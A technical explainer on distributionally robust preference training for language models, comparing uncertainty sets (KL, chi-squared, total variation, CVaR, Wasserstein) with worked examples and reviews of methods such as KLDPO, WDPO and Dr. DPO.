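# Choosing the uncertainty set when alignment training optimizes for the worst case

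## What changes when preference training targets the worst case

In preference training, developers collect comparisons between pairs of responses and adjust a language model to produce more of what people preferred. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it as one of three kinds of training that now follow pretraining on web text. Instruction fine-tuning comes first and teaches the question-and-answer format. Preference training shapes style and other qualities that people recognise but find hard to specify, and a newer kind of reinforcement learning trains the model on problems whose answers a program can check.

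Standard preference training maximizes average reward or average agreement with the recorded comparisons. In a robust method, the developer first defines an uncertainty set, a collection of data distributions, labels, user groups or reward functions, any of which might be the true one. The developer then trains the model to do as well as possible in the worst case, which is the least favourable member of that set.

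### The average inside ordinary preference training

The raw material is the preference pair: a prompt $x$, a response $y^+$ that the labeller preferred, and a response $y^-$ that the labeller rejected. Most methods connect these pairs to a numerical reward $r(x,y)$ through the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

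The chance that someone prefers the first response depends only on how far its reward exceeds the other's. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 about 73%, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Lambert points out that adding the same constant to every reward changes none of these probabilities. Comparisons therefore reveal only differences in reward, not its level. This limit matters a good deal when training targets the worst case.

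Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the Bradley–Terry model in two steps. The first fits a reward model, usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, by minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+,y^-)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)\Big].$$

This loss is small when the reward model scores the preferred response well above the rejected one across the dataset $\mathcal{D}$. The second step trains the policy $\pi(y\mid x)$, which is the language model regarded as a probability distribution over responses:

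$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The policy should earn a high average reward without moving far from the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the model before preference training. KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty matters because the reward model is accurate only on responses similar to those it was trained on, and because an unrestrained policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

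The same paper introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the separate reward model. The RLHF objective has an exact solution, $\pi(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, so it is possible to run the formula backwards and read off the reward that a given policy implies. That reward is $\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Since the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences, the extra term cancels, and the reward-model loss becomes a loss on the policy itself:

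$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma(m_\pi)\big], \qquad m_\pi = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}.$$

DPO lowers this loss by making preferred responses more likely, relative to the reference policy, than rejected ones. The margin $m_\pi$ is the difference between the implied rewards of the two responses. When training starts from the reference policy, every margin is zero and every pair has a loss of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. A pair with margin 2 has a loss of 0.13, and a wrongly ordered pair with margin $-2$ has a loss of 2.13. The gradient also puts more weight on the wrongly ordered pair, so DPO already emphasizes pairs the policy gets wrong, but it still minimizes an average over the dataset.

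That average, written $\mathbb{E}$ in each formula, rests on an assumption that *TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) states for DPO: minimizing loss on the recorded pairs is the right aim if preferences in deployment follow the same distribution as preferences in training. Averaging also implicitly settles disagreements between people. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) shows that fitting one reward to pooled comparisons amounts to fitting the mixture of all groups' preferences, each weighted by its share of the data. The paper also proves a lower bound on the resulting error for any one group, and this bound rises as the group's preferences become more distinctive and its share of the data shrinks.

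### The worst-case objective and its origins

The robust version keeps the loss $\ell$ and changes what happens to it. Let $\xi$ stand for one observation, such as a preference pair, and let $\mathcal{U}$ be the uncertainty set:

$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{Q\in\mathcal{U}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim Q}\big[\ell(\pi;\xi)\big].$$

Worst-case training evaluates each policy under the distribution $Q$ in the uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$ that makes its expected loss largest, then chooses the policy for which this largest loss is smallest. If $\mathcal{U}$ contains only the training distribution, the maximum is over a single distribution and the formula reduces to ordinary training. When the uncertainty is about rewards, the same idea means maximizing the smallest expected reward.

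The criterion is much older than language models. Wald (1949), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, considered a statistician who knows only that the true distribution belongs to some admissible class, and whose loss depends on both the decision and the truth. He used the theory of two-person zero-sum games to prove that, under weak conditions, minimax solutions exist. These are decision rules whose largest expected loss is as small as possible. The formula is still easiest to picture as a game in which one player commits to a policy and an opponent then picks the truth. A biographical entry at the University of St Andrews credits Wald with introducing the principle but notes some disagreement over how much he owed to John von Neumann's 1928 paper.

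Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) trace the history of worst-case optimization in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*. In 1973 Soyster proposed robust optimization, in which unknown quantities may take any value in a set, without assigned probabilities. This treats extreme values the same as ordinary ones and can make decisions overly cautious. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) instead takes the worst case over probability distributions, so the loss under each distribution is still an average. Herbert Scarf had pioneered it in 1958 with a stock-ordering problem in which he assumed that only the mean and variance of demand were known. But very different distributions can share a mean and variance, and sets defined this way always include some implausible ones. In the 2010s researchers turned to sets that contain every distribution within a stated distance of the observed data,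 and much of the work on robust preference training has adopted this approach.

### Four choices inside one symbol

A set of the distance-based kind has the form

$$\mathcal{U} = \{\,Q : D(Q,\widehat{P}) \le \rho\,\}.$$

Dong (2026), in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, writes robust DPO this way, with the DPO loss inside the expectation. The developer has to choose what $Q$ describes, the nominal model $\widehat{P}$ at the centre, the distance measure $D$, and the radius $\rho$.

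The choice of what $Q$ describes has the widest consequences. Jian and Yang break a preference dataset into the shares of different groups, the prompts within each group, the response pairs for each prompt, and the label on each pair. They hold the response pairs fixed, because an offline dataset already contains them, and let the other parts vary, each with its own distance and radius. Most earlier methods let fewer parts vary. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) introduced GR-DPO, which lets only the group shares change. It keeps each group's data as it was in training, so it offers no protection if a group starts asking different questions. The reward function can vary too. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) turns a worst case over plausible rewards into a single, more pessimistic reward.

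The nominal model is whatever estimate the developer already has, typically the training data, a table of preference probabilities or a learned reward. Some uncertainty sets have no nominal model. GR-DPO, for example, takes the worst case over all possible mixtures of the groups, whatever their proportions in the training data. Jian and Yang instead centre the set on those proportions and limit how far the group shares may move from them.

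The choice of distance determines which departures from the data count as small. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) varies the probability that people prefer one response to another and measures the change by KL divergence. If the data put that probability at 0.6, moving it to 0.5, where the advantage disappears, uses about 0.02 of the allowed divergence. Moving it from 0.9 to 0.5 uses about 0.51, some 25 times as much. The worst case under this distance therefore erases narrow majorities before large ones. This suits the problem the paper addresses, which it calls fragile consensus, where a policy can concentrate on responses whose lead over the alternatives is too small to distinguish from noise. A divergence such as KL reweights the examples already in the data, while a Wasserstein distance lets probability move to nearby examples that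 were not in the data. Dong therefore warns that the radius alone does not define which shifts a method covers.

The radius limits how far the opponent may depart from the nominal model in total. At a radius of zero, the set contains only the nominal model. Ahmed and colleagues suggest either leaving the radius to expert judgement or setting it from statistical bounds, so that the set contains every preference table that is plausible given the sample.

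Once the four choices are made, if the true distribution $Q^\star$ belongs to $\mathcal{U}$, the expected loss under $Q^\star$ cannot exceed the maximum over $\mathcal{U}$, because $Q^\star$ is one of the candidates in that maximum. Ahmed and colleagues state the corresponding result for win rates: their ideal robust policy has a minimum win rate that holds for every preference table in the set and against every competing policy. The result does not cover tables outside the set. The guarantee is weakened further because the exact problem is hard to compute, so they solve a substitute whose value never exceeds the true worst-case value, apart from a small error they can control. They say their experiments illustrate the method but do not verify any guarantee.

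### Two groups and three responses

A small example shows how much the set can matter. Suppose a model can give one of three responses to a prompt, and two groups of users value them as follows.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (80% of users) | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Group B (20% of users) | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Average over users | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.68 |

Without the KL penalty, a policy that maximizes the average reward always gives response 1, for an average of 0.8, and group B gets nothing. Training on pooled comparisons gives a similar result. Under the Bradley–Terry model, 73% of group A and 27% of group B would pick response 1 over response 2, or about 64% overall. The reward gap that fits this figure is 0.57 in favour of response 1, which is close to the average gap of 0.6 but doesn't describe either group.

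When the uncertainty set contains both groups, training maximizes the value that the worse-off group receives. Response 3 alone gives group A 0.7 and group B 0.6, and mixing in a little of response 2 helps B at A's expense. If response 3 has probability $p$ and response 2 has probability $1-p$, group A gets $0.7p$ and group B gets $0.6p + (1-p) = 1 - 0.4p$. These values are equal at $p = 10/11$, where both groups get $7/11$, or about 0.636.

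No policy can do better for the worse-off group. In a hypothetical population that is 4/11 A and 7/11 B, response 1 has an average value of 4/11, and responses 2 and 3 each average exactly 7/11. No policy can average more than 7/11 in that population, so none can give both groups more than 7/11. The robust policy is thus an optimal policy for a population that is 64% B, although B's real share is 20%. Among the actual users, the average falls from 0.8 to 0.636, with a range of compromises in between. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that their own method's worst-group objective may be overly conservative and lower average performance.

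That set allowed any mixture of the two groups, but a radius would restrict it. Suppose A's share may differ from 80% by at most $\rho$. For two groups, this difference is the total variation distance, which Jian and Yang use for group shares. If $\rho$ is below about 0.13, A always makes up at least two thirds of the population, and response 1 is still the best choice in the worst case. If $\rho$ is between 0.13 and about 0.44, the robust policy gives response 3 every time. The mixture with response 2 appears only at larger values of $\rho$, when the set includes populations where A's share is under 4/11. The developer could therefore end up with any of three policies for the same users with the same tastes, depending on how far they think the population might shift.

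The example also depends on the two groups' values sharing a common scale, which preference pairs cannot establish. Adding 1 to each of group B's values makes its row 1, 2 and 1.6 and leaves every comparison B would make unchanged. But B now gets at least 1 from any response, A is always worse off than B or tied with it, and the worst-case policy goes back to response 1. Taking a worst case over rewards therefore requires first deciding where each reward's zero lies. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), for instance, normalizes rewards to have mean zero and variance one under the reference policy.

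Two more changes to the example show why the uncertainty set is hard to choose. First, suppose the real users include a third group that the developer left out of the set, which values response 1 at 1 and the others at 0. The guarantee of 0.636 doesn't cover this group. The robust policy never gives response 1, so the group gets a value of 0, whereas ordinary average training would have given it 1.

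Second, suppose the developer adds a hypothetical group out of caution. Its members value responses 1 and 2 at 0.5 each and response 3 at 0. The best worst-case policy now drops response 3 and splits evenly between the other two, so A, B and the new group all get 0.5. If the new group does not exist, A and B have each fallen from 0.636 to 0.5 with no benefit to anyone. The worst-case objective has no term for how likely each group in the set is, so any group that can become the worst case can change the policy, however implausible it is. Adding a group that values every response at 0.9 would have changed nothing, because that group would never be the worst case.

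If the uncertainty set is loose enough, the objective stops being informative. According to *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, when nothing constrains the reward function, every policy that might do even one thing absent from the data looks equally bad in the worst case. Some researchers respond by changing the criterion. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses regret, which measures how far a policy falls short of the best policy for each possible truth. Under any criterion, someone still has to decide which truths are possible. The set needs to be wide enough for the guarantee to cover real users, but not so wide that users who don't exist influence the model. Developers therefore have to choose which departures from the training data to include, and how much average helpfulness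 to give up to guard against them.

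## Sets of data distributions around the training set

The most permissive sets in common use contain distributions over whole preference pairs, so prompts, responses and labels can all change at once. A dataset of $n$ pairs gives each pair a weight of $1/n$. When a KL, chi-squared or total variation distance defines the set, the opponent keeps the same pairs and chooses new weights $q_1,\dots,q_n$ that add up to 1:

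$$\max_{q}\;\sum_{i=1}^n q_i\,\ell_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad D(q,\,1/n)\le\rho.$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the DPO loss of pair $i$ under the current policy, and it is the only property of the pair that enters this problem. A pair can have a high loss because its topic is rare in the data, because people disagree about it, or because a labeller clicked the wrong button, and the formula does not distinguish these cases.

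### KL sets and exponential weights

For KL divergence, calculus gives the worst weights exactly. Attach a multiplier $\tau$ to the radius constraint and a multiplier $\mu$ to the requirement that the weights add up to 1:

$$\sum_i q_i\ell_i-\tau\Big(\sum_i q_i\log(nq_i)-\rho\Big)-\mu\Big(\sum_i q_i-1\Big).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $q_i$ to zero gives $\ell_i-\tau(\log(nq_i)+1)-\mu=0$, and solving for $q_i$ gives

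$$q_i=\frac{e^{\ell_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/\tau}}.$$

The weight on each pair grows exponentially with its loss. The temperature $\tau$ depends on the radius: the further the set reaches, the lower the temperature and the more uneven the weights. Substituting the weights back turns a search over $n$ numbers into a search over one, which is known as the dual form:

$$\min_{\tau>0}\;\Big\{\tau\rho+\tau\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_i e^{\ell_i/\tau}\Big)\Big\}.$$

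For example, four pairs with losses of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 2.0 have an average loss of 0.8. At a temperature of 0.5, the worst-case weights are about 0.02, 0.04, 0.05 and 0.89, which give a weighted loss of 1.82. These weights correspond to a radius of about 0.91, and the largest possible KL divergence with four pairs is 1.39.

Now suppose the fourth pair is mislabelled. A loss of 2.0 means a margin of about −1.85, so the policy already favours the response that people actually preferred. With the correct label, the loss would be 0.15, the lowest of the four. With the wrong label, the pair gets 89% of the weight, and training mainly pushes the policy to reverse a correct ordering. Ordinary DPO also emphasises wrongly ordered pairs, but less strongly. Its gradient multiplies each pair's contribution by $\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is its margin, which gives the fourth pair 47% of the total. The KL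 weights raise that share to 95%.

### Chi-squared, total variation and CVaR

Other distances respond differently to a high loss. The chi-squared divergence is half the average of $(nq_i-1)^2$, and its worst weights are linear in the loss above a threshold: $q_i\propto\max(\ell_i-\eta,0)$. While the radius is small enough that no weight reaches zero, the worst-case loss is simply the mean plus $\sqrt{2\rho}$ times the standard deviation of the losses. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, give the dual for any radius:

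$$\min_{\eta}\;\Big\{\eta+\sqrt{1+2\rho}\,\Big(\frac1n\sum_i\max(\ell_i-\eta,0)^2\Big)^{1/2}\Big\}.$$

Total variation is half the sum of the absolute changes in weight. The opponent takes a share $\rho$ of the weight away from the lowest-loss pairs and puts all of it on the single highest-loss pair. The worst-case loss is therefore

$$(1-\rho)\times(\text{average loss of the worst } 1-\rho \text{ of the data})+\rho\times(\text{largest loss}).$$

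CVaR is the average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases. It is also a worst case over a set, which contains every distribution that gives no pair more than $1/\alpha$ times its original weight. Its dual is

$$\min_{\eta}\;\Big\{\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_i\max(\ell_i-\eta,0)\Big\}.$$

The table shows the worst weights for the same four losses. Each set is just large enough to give the fourth pair half of the weight, so that the sets are comparable.

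| Set | Loss 0.2 | Loss 0.4 | Loss 0.6 | Loss 2.0 | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL, $\rho=0.147$ | 0.144 | 0.166 | 0.190 | 0.500 | 1.21 |
| Chi-squared, $\rho=0.174$ | 0.125 | 0.167 | 0.208 | 0.500 | 1.22 |
| Total variation, $\rho=0.25$ | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 1.25 |
| CVaR, $\alpha=0.5$ | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.30 |

The differences are small with four pairs but grow with the dataset. Among 10,000 pairs, a total variation radius of 0.1 puts a tenth of the weight on one pair, while CVaR at $\alpha=0.1$ gives no pair more than a thousandth. A single bad label can therefore dominate training under total variation but not under CVaR. CVaR protects much less when errors are common. If 5% of the labels are wrong and those pairs have the highest losses, CVaR at $\alpha=0.1$ puts half of the weight on them.

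### Whether reweighting changes the trained model

A policy trained on the worst weights may not differ usefully from an ordinary one. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) proved in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that in classification it often does not. Their first theorem concerns the error rate, which counts every mistake as 1 and every correct answer as 0. The opponent can then only move weight from correct answers to mistakes, so the worst-case error depends only on the ordinary error, and the model that is better on average is also better in the worst case. For example, with a total variation radius of 0.2, a model that gets 10% of cases wrong has a worst-case error of 30%, and a model that gets 15% wrong has 35%.

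This theorem applies to preference accuracy, the share of held-out pairs that a model orders correctly. Choosing between trained models by worst-case accuracy over a divergence set selects the same one as choosing by plain accuracy, unless the set is so large that the worst-case accuracy is zero.

Hu and colleagues also analyze the smooth loss that training uses instead of the error rate. They show that any stationary point of the robust objective is also a stationary point of ordinary training with a steeper loss that penalizes bad mistakes more heavily. With unlimited data and a fully flexible model, some solution of the robust problem makes the same predictions as the best ordinary classifier for the training distribution.

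The DPO loss is a logistic classification loss on the margin, so these results go a long way towards covering it. For a KL set the steeper loss has a simple form. Since $e^{\ell/\tau}=\sigma(m)^{-1/\tau}$, a pair of responses where a share $p$ of people prefer the first contributes

$$p\,\sigma(m)^{-1/\tau}+(1-p)\,\sigma(-m)^{-1/\tau}$$

to the average inside the dual. If the policy can give every pair its own margin, the minimum is at

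$$m=\frac{\tau}{1+\tau}\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Ordinary DPO sets the margin to $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the share of people who prefer the first response. The robust margin has the same sign but is closer to zero. If 80% of people prefer the first response, ordinary DPO gives a preference probability of 80%, while robust DPO at a temperature of 0.5 gives 61%.

When the Bradley–Terry model holds, the log-odds are differences in true reward, so robust training shrinks every reward difference by the same factor. This produces the same policy as ordinary DPO with $\beta$ multiplied by $(1+\tau)/\tau$, which triples $\beta$ at a temperature of $\tau = 0.5$.

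The objection therefore still applies in part. The robust policy ranks responses in the same order as the ordinary policy, but its smaller margins keep it closer to the reference policy, which affects the output because a language model samples its responses. In this idealized case, a developer could get the same effect by increasing DPO's existing β parameter. Any further benefit must come from the limits of real models and datasets, where preference pairs share the same parameters and giving more weight to one kind of prompt improves responses to it but worsens responses to others.

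Hu and colleagues attribute the problem partly to letting an opponent weight every example separately. To address this, their structured method sorts the data into categories and lets only the category shares change, which is close to what GR-DPO does with groups of users. They measured error under the worst shift in category shares in twelve comparisons on standard datasets, and the unrestricted KL method beat ordinary training in only two. In one test on letter recognition, worst-case error was 36.6% for ordinary training, 34.7% for the unrestricted method and 22.5% for the structured method. The structured method's average error was 19.3%, compared with 14.3% for ordinary training.

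### Wasserstein sets and the cost of moving a text

A Wasserstein set can include prompts that nobody collected. Moving probability from an observed pair to a new one has a cost $d$ that depends on how different the two are. For the version that uses squared distances, the dual is

$$\min_{\eta\ge0}\;\Big\{\eta\rho^2+\frac1n\sum_i\max_{\xi'}\big[\ell(\xi')-\eta\,d(\xi',\xi_i)^2\big]\Big\}.$$

Each observed pair $\xi_i$ moves to the point $\xi'$ that maximizes the loss minus a penalty of $\eta$ times the distance moved.

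The cost $d$ determines which new pairs are within reach, so it matters more than the choice of Wasserstein distance itself. If the cost counts changed words, "Is it safe to mix bleach and water?" is close to "Is it safe to mix bleach and vinegar?", which needs a different answer, and far from its own Portuguese translation, which needs the same one. A cost based on meaning would put the translation close and the vinegar question far away. If every change has the same cost, however large the change, the order-1 Wasserstein distance becomes total variation over all possible texts, and the opponent can move a share $\rho$ of the data to the worst possible text, including gibberish.

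In practice most methods measure distance between embeddings, the vectors that a language model uses to represent tokens. For small moves, the maximization then has a simple answer. If the opponent moves pair $i$ by a vector $\delta_i$, its loss rises by about $\nabla\ell_i\cdot\delta_i$, where the gradient is with respect to the input and not the model's parameters. When the mean squared length of the moves is at most $\rho^2$, the best plan moves each pair along its own gradient, by a distance proportional to the gradient's length. The robust loss becomes

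$$\frac1n\sum_i\ell_i+\rho\,\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_i\|\nabla\ell_i\|^2}.$$

Training on a small Wasserstein set is approximately ordinary training plus a penalty on how sharply the loss changes with the input. The pairs whose loss is most sensitive to the input therefore matter most, and these need not be the pairs with the highest loss. A wrong label still has some influence because the gradient of the DPO loss contains the factor $\sigma(-m)$. But this factor never exceeds 1, whereas the ratio between the KL weights of two pairs has no upper limit.

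A small step away from a token's vector in embedding space usually lands on a vector that belongs to no token, so the penalty guards against inputs that no user could type. It is an empirical question whether the penalty also protects against real rewordings. Jian and Yang also perturb prompts in embedding space, following earlier work on fine-tuning language models.

### KLDPO and WDPO

*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) gives two practical algorithms, one for the KL set and one for the Wasserstein set. Both approximate the minimax DPO objective, with the training data as the nominal model.

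KLDPO fixes the temperature instead of the radius. At each step it computes the DPO losses in a batch, weights each pair in proportion to $\exp((\ell_i-\bar\ell)/\tau)$, where $\bar\ell$ is the average loss, and follows the gradient of the weighted loss. Each processor holds only a few pairs, so the algorithm first gathers the losses from all processors to reduce noise. Because the temperature is fixed, the effective radius changes during training. All the losses are equal at the start, so KLDPO is initially identical to DPO, and the weights become uneven only as the losses spread out.

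WDPO adds the gradient penalty. Tokens are integers, so the loss has no gradient with respect to them, and Xu and colleagues differentiate with respect to the output of the embedding layer instead. They also drop the square root in the penalty because its estimates are noisy on small batches. They justify this with the inequality $\sqrt{x}\le x$, which fails for $0<x<1$. When the squared gradient is 0.01, the simplified penalty is a tenth of the original and therefore not an upper bound on it. The formal set also allows labels to change, but a gradient with respect to the text doesn't account for those changes.

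The first experiment used GPT-2 and a classifier that scored text for emotions. The training preferences came from a mixture of two rewards, one for fear and one for anger, with most of the weight on fear. The models were then evaluated as the mixture shifted towards anger. DPO did best near the training mixture, but its performance dropped steeply as the mixture shifted. KLDPO and WDPO stayed roughly level and did better than DPO under the larger shifts, which is the trade-off the theory predicts.

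The next experiment used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and prompts from HelpSteer2, a public preference dataset. The preferences came from ArmoRM, a reward model that scores qualities such as honesty and coherence separately. The training objective was an equal mixture of two qualities, and the tests covered five scores, three of them absent from training. Both robust methods beat DPO on all five. This is odd for a worst-case method, which should gain on the shifted objectives and lose something on the original ones. Gains on all five suggest that the reweighting and the penalty also reduce overfitting.

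In the largest experiment, the researchers trained models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. For each HelpSteer2 prompt, they sampled ten responses and used the ones that ArmoRM scored highest and lowest as the preference pair. They then tested the trained models on six public benchmarks. The table gives the scores on three of the benchmarks and the mean of all six.

| Model and method | Instruction following (IFEval) | Mathematics (MATH) | Multistep reasoning (MuSR) | Mean of six |
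|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, DPO | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| 1B, KLDPO, $\tau=0.05$ | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| 1B, WDPO, penalty 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| 3B, DPO | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| 3B, KLDPO, $\tau=0.005$ | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| 3B, WDPO, penalty 0.005 | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| 8B, DPO | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 8B, KLDPO, $\tau=0.01$ | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.42 |

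At 8 billion parameters, instruction following and mathematics account for the whole rise in the mean, and multistep reasoning falls. WDPO has no result at that size because it computes two gradients per step and the researchers ran short of computing power.

The 8B model trained with DPO scores lower in mathematics than the 1B model does, which suggests that DPO damaged it. KLDPO may have helped mainly by changing the model less. The comparison has no row for the untrained Llama models, so we can't tell whether KLDPO improved the models or only damaged them less. The idealized result above also suggests that KLDPO changes the model less. All the Llama runs used $\beta=0.01$, and at a temperature of 0.005 the KL-robust optimum is the ordinary DPO optimum with $\beta$ at about 2. Real training stops well short of any optimum, so this figure is only a rough guide. Running ordinary DPO at several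 larger values of $\beta$ would test this explanation and take little compute.

The effect of a given temperature depends on how much the losses vary. With $\beta=0.01$, losses stay close together. A pair with a margin of zero has a loss of 0.69, while a pair where training has raised the preferred response's log-probability by 10 relative to the rejected one has a loss of 0.64. At a temperature of 0.005, the first pair gets about 17,000 times the weight of the second, so each update depends almost entirely on the few pairs in the batch with the highest losses. At a temperature of 5, used in some of the ArmoRM runs, the two weights differ by 1%. The WDPO penalty ranged from 0.005 on the Llama models to 100 on GPT-2. A developer can't tell directly from either the temperature or the penalty how large a shift the model can withstand.

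### Total variation and shifted prompts

*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) addresses a narrower problem, in which users ask different questions from those in the training data. It applies total variation sets to reward-model training, the reinforcement learning step that follows, and DPO. In every case, a solver finds the worst-case weights for the examples in each small batch, and the rest of the training code stays the same.

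The experiments used Gemma-2B-it, a small Google model, trained on 400,000 comparisons from the Unified-Feedback collection. The table shows accuracy in percent as the radius grows. RewardBench is a benchmark for reward models. The DPO columns use held-out Unified-Feedback data and two unfamiliar datasets.

| Radius | Reward model: RewardBench | DPO: Unified-Feedback | DPO: HHH Alignment | DPO: MT-Bench |
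|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 72.3 | 60.9 | 69.2 | 61.1 |
| 0.1 | 72.7 | 61.3 | 68.9 | 61.9 |
| 0.2 | 72.9 | 61.7 | 69.0 | 62.5 |
| 0.4 | 61.0 | 62.2 | 68.5 | 64.4 |
| 0.6 | 56.2 | 63.8 | 69.3 | 64.1 |
| 0.8 | 54.1 | 64.4 | 70.6 | 63.5 |
| 1.0 | 46.4 | 64.5 | 64.5 | 62.5 |

A small radius helps the reward model only slightly and unevenly. At a radius of 0.2, accuracy on reasoning rises from 66.8% to 71.4%, but accuracy on difficult chat comparisons falls from 45.0% to 42.5%. At larger radii, accuracy collapses, ending below the 50% expected from guessing. This is roughly what the formula implies, since a radius of 1 puts all the weight on the highest-loss pair in each batch. The failure also varies widely between runs. Over five runs at the largest radius, accuracy on reasoning averaged 44.7%, with a standard error of 10.9 points, but one run scored above 70% on every reasoning subset.

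DPO tolerates much larger radii. But it also improves on held-out data from its own training distribution, by 3.6 points at the largest radius, and protection against unfamiliar prompts cannot explain that gain. More likely, extra weight on difficult pairs improves training in general, at least with these settings.

In the reinforcement learning step, the gains were about one or two points at the best radius and absent at many others. The opponent in this step picks prompts where the policy earns the least reward. But preference pairs do not fix the level of reward for any prompt, so which prompts count as the worst depends partly on arbitrary features of the learned reward, a problem that DPO avoids.

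Mandal and colleagues suggest designing distances for text. A total variation set doesn't account for similarity between prompts, so the opponent can double the weight on one question about tax law while removing a nearly identical one.

### Telling hard examples from wrong ones

Each of the reweighting methods above becomes more fragile when the data contain errors. One response is to reverse the direction of the weighting. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, introduced Dr. DPO, short for "Distributionally Robustifying DPO", with the loss

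$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Dr. DPO}}=-\beta'\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_i e^{-\ell_i/\beta'}\Big).$$

Dr. DPO weights each pair in proportion to $e^{-\ell_i/\beta'}$. The exponent has the opposite sign from the one in the KL-robust loss, so pairs with a low loss count for more. For losses of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 2.0 and $\beta'=0.5$, the weights are about 0.47, 0.31, 0.21 and 0.01. The paper starts by maximizing the log-likelihood over distributions near the data, which selects the most favourable distribution in the set. In its toy example, the method gives all the weight to a correctly labelled pair and none to a flipped one, and the paper describes this best-case distribution as the worst case.

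Dr. DPO is therefore an optimistic method, despite its name. According to Kuhn and colleagues, the statistician Peter Huber coined the term "distributional robustness" in 1981 for methods that withstand outliers, and optimizing for the best distribution in a set recovers many of the estimators from that field. Dr. DPO is robust in Huber's sense, but it gives no guarantee for users whose preferences differ from those in the data. The paper states an upper bound on the loss under a nearby distribution, but the bound cannot hold for every distribution in the set, because the set includes the training distribution, whose average loss is never below the Dr. DPO loss.

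Dr. DPO works well against random label errors. Wu and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, an open model, on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues after flipping some of the labels. With no labels flipped, DPO ordered 63.6% of test pairs correctly and Dr. DPO 66.2%. With 40% flipped, DPO ordered 55.2% correctly and Dr. DPO 58.8%. GPT-4 also compared the models' responses with the preferred responses in the dataset. With 40% of labels flipped, DPO's responses won 49.0% of the time and Dr. DPO's 61.7%. With none flipped, Dr. DPO's won only 56.7% of the time. There is no obvious reason why corrupting the data would improve the responses, so the win rates are probably quite noisy.

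Dr. DPO disadvantages people in the minority because it handles consistent disagreement as if it were labelling error. At the recommended setting of $\beta'=1$, the loss is $-\log$ of the average probability that the model assigns to the recorded labels. If 60% of people prefer one response and 40% the other, a flexible model maximizes that average by pushing the margin towards infinity in favour of the majority. Ordinary DPO would settle at a margin of 0.41, which reproduces the 60/40 split.

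Zhai and colleagues tried to keep the pessimism of worst-case training while discarding only the errors in the data. They first showed how much damage errors do on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. On the original data, CVaR and chi-squared training were less accurate than ordinary training, both on average and for the worst-off demographic group, and their accuracy fluctuated from one pass through the data to the next. They then removed the 1,000 training examples (out of 5,049) that an ordinary model fitted worst, and the instability disappeared. Flipping 20% of the remaining labels brought it back, while ordinary training lost only a little accuracy.

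DORO sorts each batch by loss, drops the fraction $\epsilon$ with the highest losses, and optimizes for the worst case over the rest. For the four losses above, with $\epsilon=0.25$ and CVaR at $\alpha=0.5$, the weights are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 0. Training therefore concentrates on difficult pairs but ignores the one with the highest loss. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) describes this filter as an "optimistic" layer added to the usual pessimism.

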